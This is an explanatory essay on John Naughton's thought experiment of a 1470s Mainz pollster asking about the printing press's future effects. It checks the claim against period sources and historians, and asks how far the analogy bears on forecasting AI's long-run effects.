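# John Naughton's Mainz survey: the printing press and humility in AI forecasting

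## The thought experiment and what Naughton uses it for

The Mainz survey is a thought experiment about how little people can know of a new technology's long-term effects. John Naughton, technology columnist for the London newspaper The Observer, presented it to his readers in June 2010 and has since retold it in a book, a book review, talks and interviews. He asks his audience to imagine a pollster in the German city of Mainz in the 1470s, some years after Johannes Gutenberg printed his Bible there. The pollster stops people on the bridge and asks what printing will do to the world. Naughton argues that nobody could have known, and that anyone who now says where the internet is taking us is in the same position. His usual subject is the internet, but in *The State of Informed Bewilderment*, a talk for the website Edge, Naughton (2018) also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies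 he is trying to understand.

Naughton is an academic as well as a journalist. When he wrote the 2010 essay, he was professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. He later became a senior research fellow at Cambridge. In *Sex and drugs and serious thought* (2000), a Times Higher Education reviewer remembered him as The Observer's television columnist before he took up the internet. He told Edge that he had written fifty columns a year since 1982.

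Gutenberg was a goldsmith in Mainz when scribes still copied books by hand. He cast separate metal letters, which a printer could set into a page, ink, press onto paper repeatedly, and then break up and reuse. A merchant, Johann Fust, financed the work, and a scribe, Peter Schoeffer, helped with it. The Irish Times article *What the world's first Zuckerberg told us about technology* likens their partnership to a modern startup. Their Bible, with 42 lines to the page, is usually dated to 1455, though buyers in Frankfurt were already looking at copies in October 1454. Naughton always uses 1455 as his starting point.

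### The question on the bridge

The essay came out on 20 June 2010, and Boing Boing recommended it the same day in *Nine things you need to know about the net* (2010). The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reprinted it in full as *The internet*. Naughton offers nine ideas for understanding the net, and the survey is part of the first, "the long view".

The year is 1472. The pollster has a clipboard and might be working for Mori, the British polling firm. Naughton goes straight to question four, which asks passers-by to rate, from one ("Not at all likely") to five ("Very likely"), the chance that Herr Gutenberg's invention will:

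- weaken the Catholic Church's hold on authority;
- drive the Reformation, the sixteenth-century revolt that split the Protestant churches from Rome;
- make modern science possible;
- bring whole new social classes and professions into being;
- change what people understand by childhood, so that they come to see it as a sheltered first stage of life.

Most of the list rests on a familiar chain of causes, which White (2012) describes in *Cybertopia, Dystopia Or More Of The Same*, a review of Naughton's book for a library journal. Cheap books spread literacy, more writers worked in languages other than Latin, and church and state lost some of their control over what people thought. Childhood's link to printing is less obvious. The cultural critic Neil Postman, whom Naughton praises elsewhere in the essay, argued in the 1980s that a society of readers needs years of schooling before adulthood,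 which led such societies to treat children as a separate group.

Naughton doesn't say how people on the bridge would have answered. He thinks merely asking the questions is enough to expose "the fatuity of the idea". James Bowman, who retold the survey in the Washington Examiner's *The Dawn of Print*, guessed that few people would have given fives. Bowman's reading is that the people of Mainz would have understood the question and got it wrong, while Naughton's is that they had no sensible way to answer it.

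Some of the absurdity comes from the vocabulary. A pedestrian in 1472 had never heard of "the Reformation", because the name refers to events that began 45 years later. Naughton seems to have noticed this. By the time of the Edge talk, the pollster asks about "something called modern science", and in 2023 Naughton put the word "scientific" in quotation marks. A pollster using the language of the day could have asked a less ridiculous question, such as whether cheap books would make it harder for bishops to control what people read.

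### How the versions differ

The setting hardly changes from one telling to the next. Each version has a pollster in Mainz, a question four, a five-point scale and five effects. The list of effects always begins with the authority of the Church and ends with childhood, but the details in between vary.

Naughton had reversed the scale by 2014. In 2010, a one meant that the effect was not at all likely. In Beyond the Book's *The Web at 25* (2014), a podcast interview, a one means "definitely yes" and a five means "definitely no", and Naughton has kept that order since. He also changed the question. In 2010 he asked how likely the effect was, which is what a forecaster would estimate, but in the later version he asks whether the respondent thinks it will happen.

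Naughton's list of effects has also changed between versions. In 2023, when he opened a review of Jeff Jarvis's book *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* with the survey, he added "a series of religious wars" to the Reformation and moved science from third place to fourth. He also wrote that printing would "foster" inquiry, a weaker claim than his earlier one that it would enable the rise of modern science. The new social classes he listed in 2010 are missing from the Edge talk, which has professions, occupations and industries, but they return in 2023. These changes don't affect his point, but they suggest that he meant the list as a lecturer's illustrations and not as a fixed set of predictions to be scored.

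### The matching interval

The change that matters most is the date, and here Naughton follows a rule. He places the survey as many years after the 1455 Bible as the present lies after 1993, the year in which, on his account, the web went mainstream. This matching interval is meant to put the people on the bridge as far into their revolution as his readers are into theirs. As a sum:

survey year = 1455 + (present year − 1993) = present year − 538

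For 2010 the gap is 17 years and the survey falls in 1472. For 2011 it is 18 years, which gives 1473.

| Version | Year of telling | Survey year Naughton uses | Survey year by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer essay | 2010 | 1472 | 1472 |
| Book, as White reports it | 2011–12 | 1473 | 1473 or 1474 |
| Beyond the Book interview | 2014 | 1476 | 1476 |
| Edge talk | 2017 | 1476 or 1478 | 1479 |
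| Review of Jarvis | 2023 | 1485 | 1485 |

The book is Naughton's *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg* (2012), which grew out of the essay and reached some shops late in 2011. The best evidence for the year in which the book sets the scene is White, who gives 1473 and counts it as eighteen years into the Gutenberg era. Bowie (2012), a blogger who reviewed the book that January, remembered the scene as set "around 1470".

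Only the Edge talk breaks the pattern. Edge published it in January 2018, but Naughton refers in it to the coming 31 October as the 500th anniversary of Martin Luther's theses, so he must have given the talk in 2017. The rule would then give 1479, but he says "around 1476 or '78" and settles on 1478, explaining that we are "about the same distance" into our own revolution. Since 1476 was exactly right for 2014, he may have been remembering an old figure. An error of one to three years doesn't matter for this kind of thought experiment.

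The choice of 1993 could do more harm. In the 2023 review Naughton ties the date to the launch of the first graphical web browser, which let ordinary users view pages with pictures and click through them. That is a reasonable starting point for the web as a mass medium, but a less obvious one for the internet, which he carefully distinguishes from the web elsewhere. He told Beyond the Book that the American military had completed the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, by 1972. If the count starts in 1972, a reader in 2010 was 38 years in, which puts the pollster in 1493.

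A commenter on a reply to the essay, published on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, went further and put the age of the digital revolution as a whole at about 70 years. That would move the survey to 1525, eight years after Luther sent out his theses, when people on the bridge would already have known about the Reformation. So the ignorance that Naughton wants his readers to recognise in themselves depends partly on the date he starts counting from.

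The thought experiment also applies only for a limited time. By Naughton's own rule, 2026 corresponds to 1488 and 2055 to 1517. If the parallel held exactly, people alive in the middle of this century would see one of the five effects begin. *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, draws the same comparison with a longer delay. According to the paper, people did not see the important effects of printing clearly for more than a hundred years, though the wait this time might be decades because things now move faster.

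### Humility, and the habits it is meant to correct

Naughton told Edge that Gutenberg is useful because "he instills in us a sense of humility". He had earlier told Beyond the Book that, while writing his book, he wanted to make people feel how little anyone understands in the middle of an upheaval. Simply stating this was less effective than describing a scene on a bridge, where a pedestrian is asked a question that the reader can answer but the pedestrian cannot.

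Naughton calls the condition "informed bewilderment", a phrase he takes from the sociologist Manuel Castells. We have plenty of news and commentary about technology but do not know what it all means. The phrase appears in the 2010 essay, and the Edge talk takes its title from it. If Castells is right, more information of the same kind will not help, so Naughton turns to the fifteenth century. He wants to break the habit of explaining the present by whatever has just happened, which he says another sociologist, Michael Mann, called "the sociology of the last five minutes".

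In 2010 Naughton's targets were commentators and consultants who repeated slogans such as "information wants to be free" or claimed that Facebook had just taken control of the internet. He thought these were only short-term extrapolations from yesterday's or today's experience. He had some sympathy for the newspapers, record companies, universities and travel agents that needed to know what would become of them, but he told them that they would have to be patient and that for some the answer would come too late. By 2023 his target was Silicon Valley, whose inhabitants, in his view, believe they have nothing to learn from history.

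Naughton also writes that people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term, an observation others usually credit to the American futurist Roy Amara. This fits a little awkwardly with the survey. Someone who knows that long-range guesses are usually too small can correct for it by guessing bigger. That is far less than knowing about the Reformation, but it is still useful, and Naughton's summary of the position, "we simply don't know", leaves it out.

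Naughton does make some predictions himself. In the Mail & Guardian text, he writes that new kinds of traffic would "undoubtedly" be running on the internet within ten years. He also argues there that the wave of disruptive software was predictable from the network's design. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, the engineers who led that design, gave the network no central owner and did not tune it for any single use, so anyone with a clever program could release it without asking permission. One could therefore expect surprises without foreseeing Napster, the file-sharing service that upended the music business in 1999. In the Edge talk, a few minutes after calling confident forecasters foolish, Naughton expects painful changes in social institutions over the next fifty to a hundred years. He seems willing to predict the general shape of a change but not its particular historical consequences.

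### The argument in steps

Naughton never sets out his reasoning formally, and the strength of his claim varies. In 2010 he wrote that nobody in 1472 could have known how profound the impact of printing would be, which is a claim about the size of the impact. In 2014 he said, "Nobody could have known. Nobody did know." Those two sentences need different evidence. A historian can check whether anybody did know by looking for predictions in letters and chronicles. Whether anybody could have known depends on what a clever and well-placed observer might have worked out from the facts then available, even if no such observer tried. By 2023 he was saying that nobody could even have guessed, which is the strongest version because a lucky guess requires no knowledge.

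His conclusion varies as well. Anyone who thinks they know where the web is heading is "either a fool or a charlatan" in the 2014 interview, while the 2023 review asks only for "a modicum of humility". Put in a form that fits most of the versions, the argument goes:

1. **The unforeseeability premise.** Nobody living soon after Gutenberg could have known the long-run effects of printing.
2. **The likeness premise.** The internet, or AI, resembles printing closely enough, and we are at an early enough point in its history, for the same ignorance to apply to us.
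3. **Conclusion.** Nobody now can know the long-run effects of the internet or AI, and confident claims about them are unwarranted.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion can be no stronger than the resemblance between the two cases. Naughton was careful about this in 2010, when he made the argument conditional on the net changing communications as much as Gutenberg's press did. But the size of that change is itself a question about long-run effects. Naughton has to be confident that the change is enormous while denying that anyone can say what it will consist of. These claims are consistent, since someone can be sure a river will flood without knowing which houses it will reach, but the claim about size needs its own evidence.

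Michael Clarke, who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen reply in September 2010, accepted that nobody in the middle of a revolution can know its long-term consequences, but he still rejected the comparison. He argued that networked computing is a far bigger change than print and is spreading far faster. If he is right, we may know less about the consequences than people in Mainz did because the change is bigger, but we may also learn them sooner because it is spreading faster.

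## Could anyone in 1473 have foreseen the effects of printing?

Enough letters, poems and edicts survive from the first decades of printing to test the claim that nobody could have foreseen its effects. Naughton's book sets the survey in 1473, when printing had spread beyond Mainz but nobody could be sure that it would last.

### What a passer-by could have seen

Printing was about twenty years old at the start of 1470, and only a few towns had presses, according to Princeton University Library's *Epilogue*. The book historian Paul Needham, quoted at length in History of Information's *From About 1440-1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*, counts 325 to 350 surviving editions from before 1470, more than 400 new ones in 1470–71 and nearly 800 in 1472–73. Printers therefore brought out about as many editions in 1472–73 as in all the years before.

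Little of this was happening in Mainz, and a pollster would have got better-informed answers in Venice. Soldiers sacked Mainz in 1462, and Gutenberg's former workers set up shops elsewhere. Peter Schoeffer stayed, but the centre of the trade was moving to Venice. Venice got its first press only in 1469, but its printers had produced 176 editions within five years, the historian Alexander Lee writes in *The war against printing*, published by Engelsberg Ideas.

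The people Naughton's pollster stops had probably not handled a printed Bible. Gutenberg's press began with a Latin grammar for schools and with papal indulgences, the certificates by which the Church reduced the penalties for sin, according to Quillette's *The Communication Revolution* (2023). The historian Andrew Pettegree considers such cheap, short, disposable printing the foundation of the early industry, as Fine Books Magazine's *Renaissance Readers* reports. Big books cost far more. A Latin dictionary from Mainz sold in 1465 for 41 guilders, as much as three scribes together earned in a year, according to Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*. Even so, by about 1470 a printed book in Italy cost roughly half as much as a handwritten one, and German prices followed within the decade.

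The business also looked fragile. Printers had to pay for type, paper and labour before they sold a single copy, and many went bankrupt in a crisis in 1472–73. Yee (2012) notes in a review of Pettegree's *The Book in the Renaissance* that most early printers failed. A careful merchant on the bridge might well have wondered whether printing would have any long-run effects.

### What people said at the time

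The first reactions to printing were mostly praise. Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, a bishop who edited texts for the first printers in Rome, called it a "holy art" in 1468 and said that even the poorest could now build a library. He had a stake in the trade, but he was right that books were getting cheaper.

Guillaume Fichet, a Sorbonne professor who helped bring three German printers to Paris, went further. C82's *Types and Type-Forms of the Fifteenth Century in France* gives a translation of his letter to a former pupil, Robert Gaguin, in which he ranked Gutenberg's invention above wine and bread because it let people pass on and preserve everything that anyone says or thinks. The letter's date is uncertain. The Paris press began work in 1470, but a later edition, *Epitre adressée à Robert Gaguin le 1er janvier 1472*, dates the letter to New Year's Day 1472. Either way, Fichet was making large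 claims about printing and posterity before Naughton's survey.

Complaints came just as early. Niccolò Perotti, archbishop of Siponto, thought printing was a great gift to mankind until he read Bussi's 1470 edition of Pliny's *Natural History* and found it full of mistakes. He proposed that the pope appoint a competent scholar, preferably himself, to check texts before Roman printers issued them. History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship* dates the proposal to 1471, but the evidence in *The First Call for Press Censorship* (1988) points to 1470. Perotti made it because printing reproduced an editor's errors in several hundred copies, not for religious, moral or political reasons. When he published his own edition of Pliny in 1473, a rival, Domizio Calderini, accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places.

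The complaint closest to Naughton's date comes from Filippo de Strata, a scribe in a religious house on the Venetian island of Murano. He addressed it to Doge Nicolò Marcello, who held office from August 1473 to December 1474. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives a translation, in which he says that printers sell love poetry so cheaply that young girls learn sin from Ovid, that ignorant men now pass for teachers, and that honest scribes are starving. He asks the Doge "to lay low the printing-presses". Lee's essay for Engelsberg Ideas says he also worried that Bibles in Italian would embolden ordinary people to interpret scripture for themselves. That worry would be remarkable in 1473, but it probably comes from Lee's other source, a poem Filippo wrote about twenty years later, because the address to the Doge contains nothing like it.

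Fear of heresy appeared in Cologne soon afterwards. By 1475 the university was approving some books before publication. In 1478 the city's leaders went to court to stop a printed book that challenged their authority. On 18 March 1479 (the date given in Hemels's *Mahnmal statt Jubiläum*), Pope Sixtus IV gave the university power to punish the printers and readers of heretical books. He also foresaw that printers might escape by moving, and told the university to inform the authorities wherever the printers went.

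On 22 March 1485 Archbishop Berthold von Henneberg of Mainz forbade anyone to translate a book into German, or to sell such a translation, unless scholars he had chosen approved it first. He confirmed the edict on 4 January 1486. The penalties were excommunication, confiscation and a fine. Berthold called printing a divine art and was proud that it came from his city, but he objected to religious books in the hands of "the common people". He asked how unlearned men and women could pick out the true meaning of scripture. According to the University Library of Bern's *Media change*, the Church feared that laymen might come to think themselves smarter than the priests.

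The date of the survey matters a good deal. If it is set in 1472 or 1473, Naughton can fairly say that no known writer had yet connected printing with a threat to the Church's authority. But his 2023 version is set in 1485, the year the most powerful man in Mainz published his worries about that threat.

### The five effects, one at a time

Naughton's list mixes different kinds of ignorance. People can sometimes see where things are heading but cannot name the event that will result, and sometimes they lack the concept they would need even to ask about it.

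**The authority of the Church.** The edicts show that by 1485 church leaders saw that printing threatened their authority, but they thought they could control the danger. They also had good reason to think printing would help them. Kawohl describes how Rudolf von Scherenberg, prince-bishop of Würzburg, commissioned a printed prayer book in 1479 so that all his clergy would use the same correct text. Rudolf also had printed sheets posted in public places during a feud with a noble family. Sachet, in *Publishing for the Popes*, argues that historians have paid too little attention to how later popes used the press. An intelligent observer could have expected printing to strengthen the bishops, and for some purposes it did.

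Nobody could have predicted Luther's part in the Reformation, since he was not born until 1483, but religious revolt was familiar. Followers of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus had fought wars over religion in the 1420s. In 1476 a shepherd and musician named Hans Böhm drew enormous crowds near Würzburg by preaching divine punishment for the clergy and an end to taxes, until the authorities burned him at the stake. Someone who remembered the Hussites and had noticed the falling price of books could have guessed that the next such preacher would reach more people.

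That person would have missed the pamphlet. Printers had to buy paper in advance, and a large book tied up their money for a long time. Naughton, drawing on Pettegree, explains how Luther got round this after 1517. A printer could fold one sheet into eight pages, which cost little to make and sold quickly if the author was exciting enough. Luther also wrote in German, for readers who had no Latin. Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, quotes him calling the press God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace". Naughton calls Luther the first person to understand the significance of the new technology, which gives too little credit to Rudolf and his broadsheets. But the example supports Naughton's case, because somebody had to invent the use of printing that did the damage, and a pedestrian could not have found it by inspecting the press.

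Nobody in 1473 had a word or a concept for modern science as an organised enterprise of experiment and publication, so nobody could say whether printing would make it possible. People did notice some of what it would need. Fichet saw that printed knowledge would last, and Perotti saw that accuracy would depend on who did the checking. They were much slower to see the value of identical copies, which let scholars in different cities discuss the same page. When clergy in Regensburg checked a new Mass book in 1485, they thanked God for the "divine miracle" that every copy matched. In Freising two years later, several people examined a new prayer book copy by copy, apparently without realising that checking one would have been enough. If people whose job was to check printed books had not grasped this after thirty years of printing, passers-by in 1473 could hardly have been expected to foresee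 modern science.

**New classes and professions** were the easiest of the five effects to foresee. Typecutters, compositors and correctors were already at work in 1473, and Filippo was complaining about what the newcomers had done to scribes. He exaggerated, but the trend was real. Needham's figures for dated manuscripts fall from 1,035 in 1466–70 to 800 in 1471–75 and 309 in 1486–90. A respondent could have predicted new trades and the ruin of scribes with some confidence, but predicting whole new social classes would have taken more imagination.

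It is not clear that printing created the idea of childhood, so there may have been nothing to foresee. The French historian Philippe Ariès argued in 1960 that medieval Europeans had no idea of childhood as a separate stage of life, and Postman's argument about readers and schooling builds on this. Many medievalists reject Ariès's claim. Nicholas Orme, for example, has collected evidence of toys, games, children's books and special rules for children from well before Gutenberg. If he is right, printing may have lengthened schooling and changed childhood, but it did not create it. People at the time could partly see that smaller change, since one of the first things Gutenberg printed was a school grammar.

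### Did printing have these effects at all?

Historians disagree about how much of Naughton's list to credit to the press, and a respondent can't have failed to foresee an effect the press didn't have.

The case for a large effect comes mainly from the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. In work she began publishing in the 1970s, she connects printing with the Renaissance, the Reformation and the rise of modern science. *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, an episode of the History of the Germans podcast, outlines how this was supposed to work. A scribe's correction improved one copy, while a printer who heard about a mistake could fix it in every copy of the next edition. Texts that existed in hundreds of copies rarely disappeared. Title pages, page numbers and indexes let readers find things. Over several generations, scholars could therefore build on an increasingly reliable stock of knowledge.

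Adrian Johns, a historian of science, disputed this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that the press did not in itself make books reliable. Printers pirated and garbled each other's books, and readers learned to trust print only because guilds, publishers and scholars spent a long time making it trustworthy. Engelsberg Ideas recounts an episode that fits his account. A very inaccurate edition of Ovid came out in Bologna shortly before Filippo wrote to the Doge. A much better one followed from Rome within months, but readers preferred the bad one because it had come out first.

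The art historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) objects to treating the press as a lone cause. She argues in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* that printed words do nothing by themselves. Someone had to make the paper and carry the books to market, and there had to be buyers who could already read. Needham's manuscript figures support her on the last point. The number of dated manuscripts almost tripled between 1426–30 and 1466–70, so Europeans wanted many more books before printers could supply them.

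Economists have tried to measure how much the press contributed to the Reformation. Rich, literate cities may have been more likely both to attract a printer and to turn Protestant, which would make the two correlate even if printing had no influence. To address this, Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, uses distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Towns closer to the birthplace of printing tended to get presses sooner, and the method assumes that distance had no other connection with religion. Rubin estimates that having at least one press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The assumption is open to doubt because towns near Mainz were also more likely to speak Luther's language, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well Rubin has accounted for such differences.

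In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold examine what printers did once they were in business. They collected every known book and pamphlet from 1454 to 1600, more than 295,000 titles in some 200 cities, according to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019). Book prices fell by 1.7% a year for over a century, which after a hundred years leaves a book at about 18% of its original price. One additional printer in a city cut prices by 25% within a decade. In an article for LSE, the two economists explain that shipping books between cities was expensive, so many printers had a local monopoly until a rival moved in.

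Competition mattered for religion too. In Dittmar and Seabold's *Media, markets and institutional change*, the towns with more competing firms in 1517 went on to print more Protestant material. To check that competition was the cause, the pair looked at what happened after the owner of a print shop died. A death could disrupt an uncompetitive local market for reasons unrelated to theology, and competition did increase after such deaths.

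These findings both support and undercut Naughton's argument. If the effect of a press depended on how many rivals its owner would face 44 years later, nobody in 1473 could have predicted it, however well they understood the machine. But if Johns and Drimmer are also right, the claim that printing would enable modern science is too simple to accept confidently even now. A sceptic on the bridge who answered "not by itself" would have been closer than Naughton to the views of some current historians.

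### A questionnaire written with hindsight

The survey's design also makes it impossible to distinguish knowledge from excitement, because all five items are things that Naughton believes happened. An enthusiast who knew nothing would get a perfect score by answering "very likely" to every question.

A fairer list would include what people at the time expected. The friar Bernardino da Feltre thought that print had enlightened people so much that nobody had any excuse left for sin. Filippo expected it to corrupt the young. Perotti feared for classical scholarship, Rudolf hoped for uniform worship, and the scribes expected to lose their income. The scribes were largely right and Rudolf got much of what he wanted, but the age of virtue Bernardino expected never came. If the survey had included these items, the people of Mainz would have got some right and some wrong, and a pollster could have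 learned which kinds of question they were good at.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The survey helps counter this bias by making readers imagine answering before the outcome was known. The bias is also a reason to be careful with Berthold's edict, which looks prophetic to us because we know about Luther. If the Church had held together, we might group the edict with Filippo's fears about Ovid.

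Naughton could reasonably answer the complaint about his list by saying that his point is that the people of Mainz could not have written the questions. Forecasters have to think of a possibility before they can rate how likely it is, so rating the five items carefully would not have helped someone who could never have come up with them. This argument seems right for modern science and probably for childhood, but it is much less convincing for the Church and the professions. Filippo raised the question of what would happen to the scribes within months of Naughton's 1473 date, and twelve years later the archbishop of Mainz was asking what ordinary people would do with the Bible.

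## Whether AI is enough like the printing press

People in Mainz failed to foresee the effects of printing, but this matters for AI only if the two cases are alike. That premise is easier to defend than it looks, because Naughton's conclusion is only about how far ahead people can see. A difference between AI and printing weakens his argument if it makes AI's long-run effects easier to foresee. His conclusion survives a difference that makes them harder to foresee, though the support for it then comes from that feature of AI rather than from the history of printing.

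### From the web to AI

All five versions of the survey are about the internet or the web. Even in his 2023 review, written after ChatGPT came out, Naughton compares printing with the web and calls the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, Gutenberg's spiritual heir.

Naughton often compares AI with other machines. Memex's *Wednesday 31 January, 2024* (2024), a month of posts from his blog, includes part of an Observer column that borrows a comparison with tractors from The Economist. Tractors existed long before they changed farming, because early models were less useful than their backers believed, the labour market had to adjust, and farmers had to reorganise their farms to use them. Naughton concluded that AI's transformations would also come more slowly than its promoters expected, with programming as a possible exception.

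Naughton used the tractor to make a forecast, but he uses the printing press as a reason not to make one. He was right to make his exception, since AI now writes a great deal of software. But theOld comparison a writer chooses affects the question they ask. Someone who starts from tractors will ask how long the change will take, while someone who starts from Gutenberg will ask whether anybody can know what the change will be. Naughton was bewildered by AI too. Later that month, after reading two essays on where it was heading, he wrote that all he had learned so far was "that I'm out of my depth".

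In June 2026, Naughton compared AI to a railway. *What links AI and JMW Turner?* (Naughton, 2026) describes *Rain, Steam, and Speed*, Turner's 1844 painting of a train crossing the Maidenhead viaduct in mist and rain. The viewer seems to be standing on the track and can't see where the train is going. Turner also painted a hare running along the line, now invisible because the paint has become transparent, and Naughton takes the hare to represent us. The viaduct was so daring that many people thought it would collapse. Naughton likens it to the data centres that companies are building for AI, except that this time the builders are laying the track while the train is already running.

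The column's argument depends on AI being "much, much less legible" than the locomotive was in 1844. Naughton says people could at least see the locomotive and work out whether to get off the track, but nobody can see what is in AI's engine. Prospect (2025) similarly objects to treating AI as a normal technology like electricity or the internet, calling AI "far more unknowable". Naughton overstates the problem when he says that all AIs are black boxes by nature. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, though not nearly enough to predict everything it will do.

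The column doesn't mention printing, but Mainz helps test its argument. A pedestrian could have walked into Schoeffer's workshop, understood the press in an afternoon, and come out knowing nothing more about the Reformation. Understanding the press was little help in predicting its distant effects, so our failure to understand AI may hinder long-range forecasts less than the painting suggests. AI's opacity makes forecasting harder mostly in the short run, for questions such as whether a system will behave next year as it did in testing.

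### Where to start the clock

Naughton's rule for dating the survey, the matching interval, makes the survey year depend on when the revolution began. Naughton starts from 1993, but for AI an obvious alternative is 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and large numbers of people first used a capable chatbot.

| Start of the revolution | Survey year that matches 2026 | Year that matches 1517 |
|---|---|---|
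| First electronic computers, about 1940 | 1541 | 2002 |
| Personal computers, about 1977 | 1504 | 2039 |
| The web goes mainstream, 1993 | 1488 | 2055 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 1459 | 2084 |

Naughton's argument is strongest if the survey is set in 1459. Gutenberg's Bible was then four years old, and Bussi, Perotti and Filippo had yet to write about printing. By 1488, Archbishop Berthold had been worrying in public about printed scripture for three years. Someone can therefore claim almost complete ignorance of where AI will lead if they date the AI revolution from ChatGPT, but not if they date it from the web.

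But the later date, ChatGPT's release in 2022, fits badly with how people have reacted. Berthold issued his edict thirty years after Gutenberg's Bible, which would put the AI counterpart to the edict in 2052, yet the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Either events are moving much faster this time, or AI's equivalent of the Bible appeared well before 2022.

The historian and novelist Ada Palmer thinks it started earlier. Paul Graham Raven's *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change* quotes an interview in which she says that people in Silicon Valley like to ask her whether they are so special that they've had six Gutenberg revolutions in a row, ten years apart. She tells them there has been only one, "the computer". She sees personal computers, the internet, mobile phones, social media and generative AI as phases of it, just as printing kept having new effects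 through pamphlets and eventually newspapers. Jeff Jarvis agrees, and called the net and AI "a continuum" when a World Economic Forum interviewer suggested that what he had written about the net could also apply to AI.

If Palmer is right, generative AI is something like the pamphlet, a new development within a revolution that was already decades old. This ought to help forecasters, who have about fifty years of evidence about how computers affect jobs, newspapers and politics, whereas people in 1459 had a few books from one town. It wouldn't help them with everything, because by 1517 Europeans had sixty years' experience of printing and still didn't foresee what Luther would do with pamphlets. Palmer's view also seems to me less convincing for AI than for phones or social media, because those gave people new ways to reach each other, while AI does some of their thinking for them.

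The starting date for printing is uncertain too. Teaching slides from Brown University date the invention of the press to 1439 and count 78 years from then to the Reformation and 166 to the first newspaper. If Naughton had started in 1439 and kept 1993 for the web, 2026 would match 1472, the year in which he first set the survey. A difference of sixteen years is small in the history of printing, but it would move the pollster from after Berthold's edict to before Filippo's complaint.

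### Clarke's objection, and a reader's reply

The formula also assumes that change happens at the same pace now as it did then. In his reply to the 2010 essay on The Scholarly Kitchen, Michael Clarke argued that it happens much faster now. He guessed that well under one per cent of people in Mainz owned a printed book in 1472, and thought it took about 150 years for anything like a print culture to emerge. The first newspaper appeared in 1605, and *Robinson Crusoe*, which he counts as the first novel, in 1719. The web had nearly two billion users 19 years after its invention.

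He also argued that Gutenberg had only found a cheaper way to make something that already existed. Networked computing changes both the information and how it travels, since nobody has to ship it by truck. Clarke wrote that Facebook is not an electronic yearbook and Google is not an electronic phone directory.

A reader named Scott replied beneath the post that Clarke had underrated the early printers. Drawing on Pettegree, he said that an ordinary person in Mainz would have known about printing from indulgences, missals and schoolbooks, even without owning any books. A dozen printers were working in Venice by 1472, and Scott compared that year's slump in the trade to the dot-com crash. He said that more than forty French-speaking cities had presses by 1472, but that must be a later figure, because France got its first press only in 1470. He was right, though, that printing also changed distribution,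 since copies of a book could now be in many places at once.

Clarke conceded that he had underestimated how fast printing spread. He still thought that searching, combining and mining information made computing different in kind, but allowed that "perhaps my argument is simply one of degree". Scott agreed that the digital change was faster and might go deeper. He thought the best parallel was how people work out the economic, social and legal arrangements a new technology needs, and that they were nowhere near finishing this for the internet.

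Clarke's point about speed is easy to add to Naughton's rule:

survey year = 1455 + s × (present year − start year)

Here *s* is the number of years of printing history that correspond to one year of ours. Naughton assumes that *s* is 1. If it is 2, then 2026 matches 1521 on the web count, four years after Luther's theses, and 1463 on the ChatGPT count. Nobody has measured *s*, and I doubt it has a single value. People can take up a new program within weeks, but schools, courts and churches may not change much faster than they used to. Most of the effects on Naughton's list required institutions to change.

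Speed probably makes the long-run effects somewhat easier to foresee. A pollster on a bridge today would meet people who have used AI, and could return in five years to check which of their expectations had held up. But Clarke's point about information itself is a reason to think the effects are harder to foresee. A bishop in 1473 could reason about cheap books because he knew what books did, but forecasters have less to go on when the product is new. A language model that writes original text on request differs more from anything before it than Facebook did from a yearbook.

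### Machines that act

A printing press only prints what somebody has typeset, whereas AI systems do research of their own, which no earlier information technology did. They have found proofs for mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps, now write and test software with little supervision.

The long-term effects of AI are harder to foresee than those of the printing press were. The hand press changed little in its first 350 years, so a forecaster could treat the machine as fixed and think about society. AI is changing quickly, partly because AI systems help to build their successors, so a forecaster has to predict the technology as well. An AI agent may also find uses for itself that its makers never considered, whereas people had to think up every important use of the press, including Luther's.

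Developers can test an agent before they release it, whereas nobody could have tested in advance how printing would contribute to the Reformation. This helps somewhat, but tests only cover situations the testers thought of, and Naughton's argument is mostly about situations nobody has thought of.

The blog New Savanna (2023) reports an exchange in which this difference came up. The biographer Walter Isaacson compared the arrival of AI with the Enlightenment, which he said the printing press had spurred. Former Google head Eric Schmidt replied that we have no "philosophical basis for interacting with an intelligence that's near our ability, but non-human". The blogger agrees with Schmidt and adds that nobody will create such a philosophy while people keep crediting the Enlightenment to Gutenberg.

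### AI as a cultural technology

The best case that AI is like the printing press comes from the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They deny that AI is a mind of any kind and call it a cultural technology. The literary scholar Ted Underwood explains that such technologies transmit and enact patterns of behaviour, and gives libraries, the printing press and language as other examples. On this view, AI's recent progress came from training models to imitate enormous collections of human writing and pictures, not from discovering a general essence of intelligence.

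Naughton has liked the idea since at least January 2024, when he told readers of Memex that Gopnik's was the first original perspective he had seen on large language models. The summary he quoted compares a model to a library catalogue. Prompting it is something like searching the shelves for passages close to your words and sampling from what comes next, except that the model composes new text rather than copying. It works the same way whether it gets a fact right or wrong.

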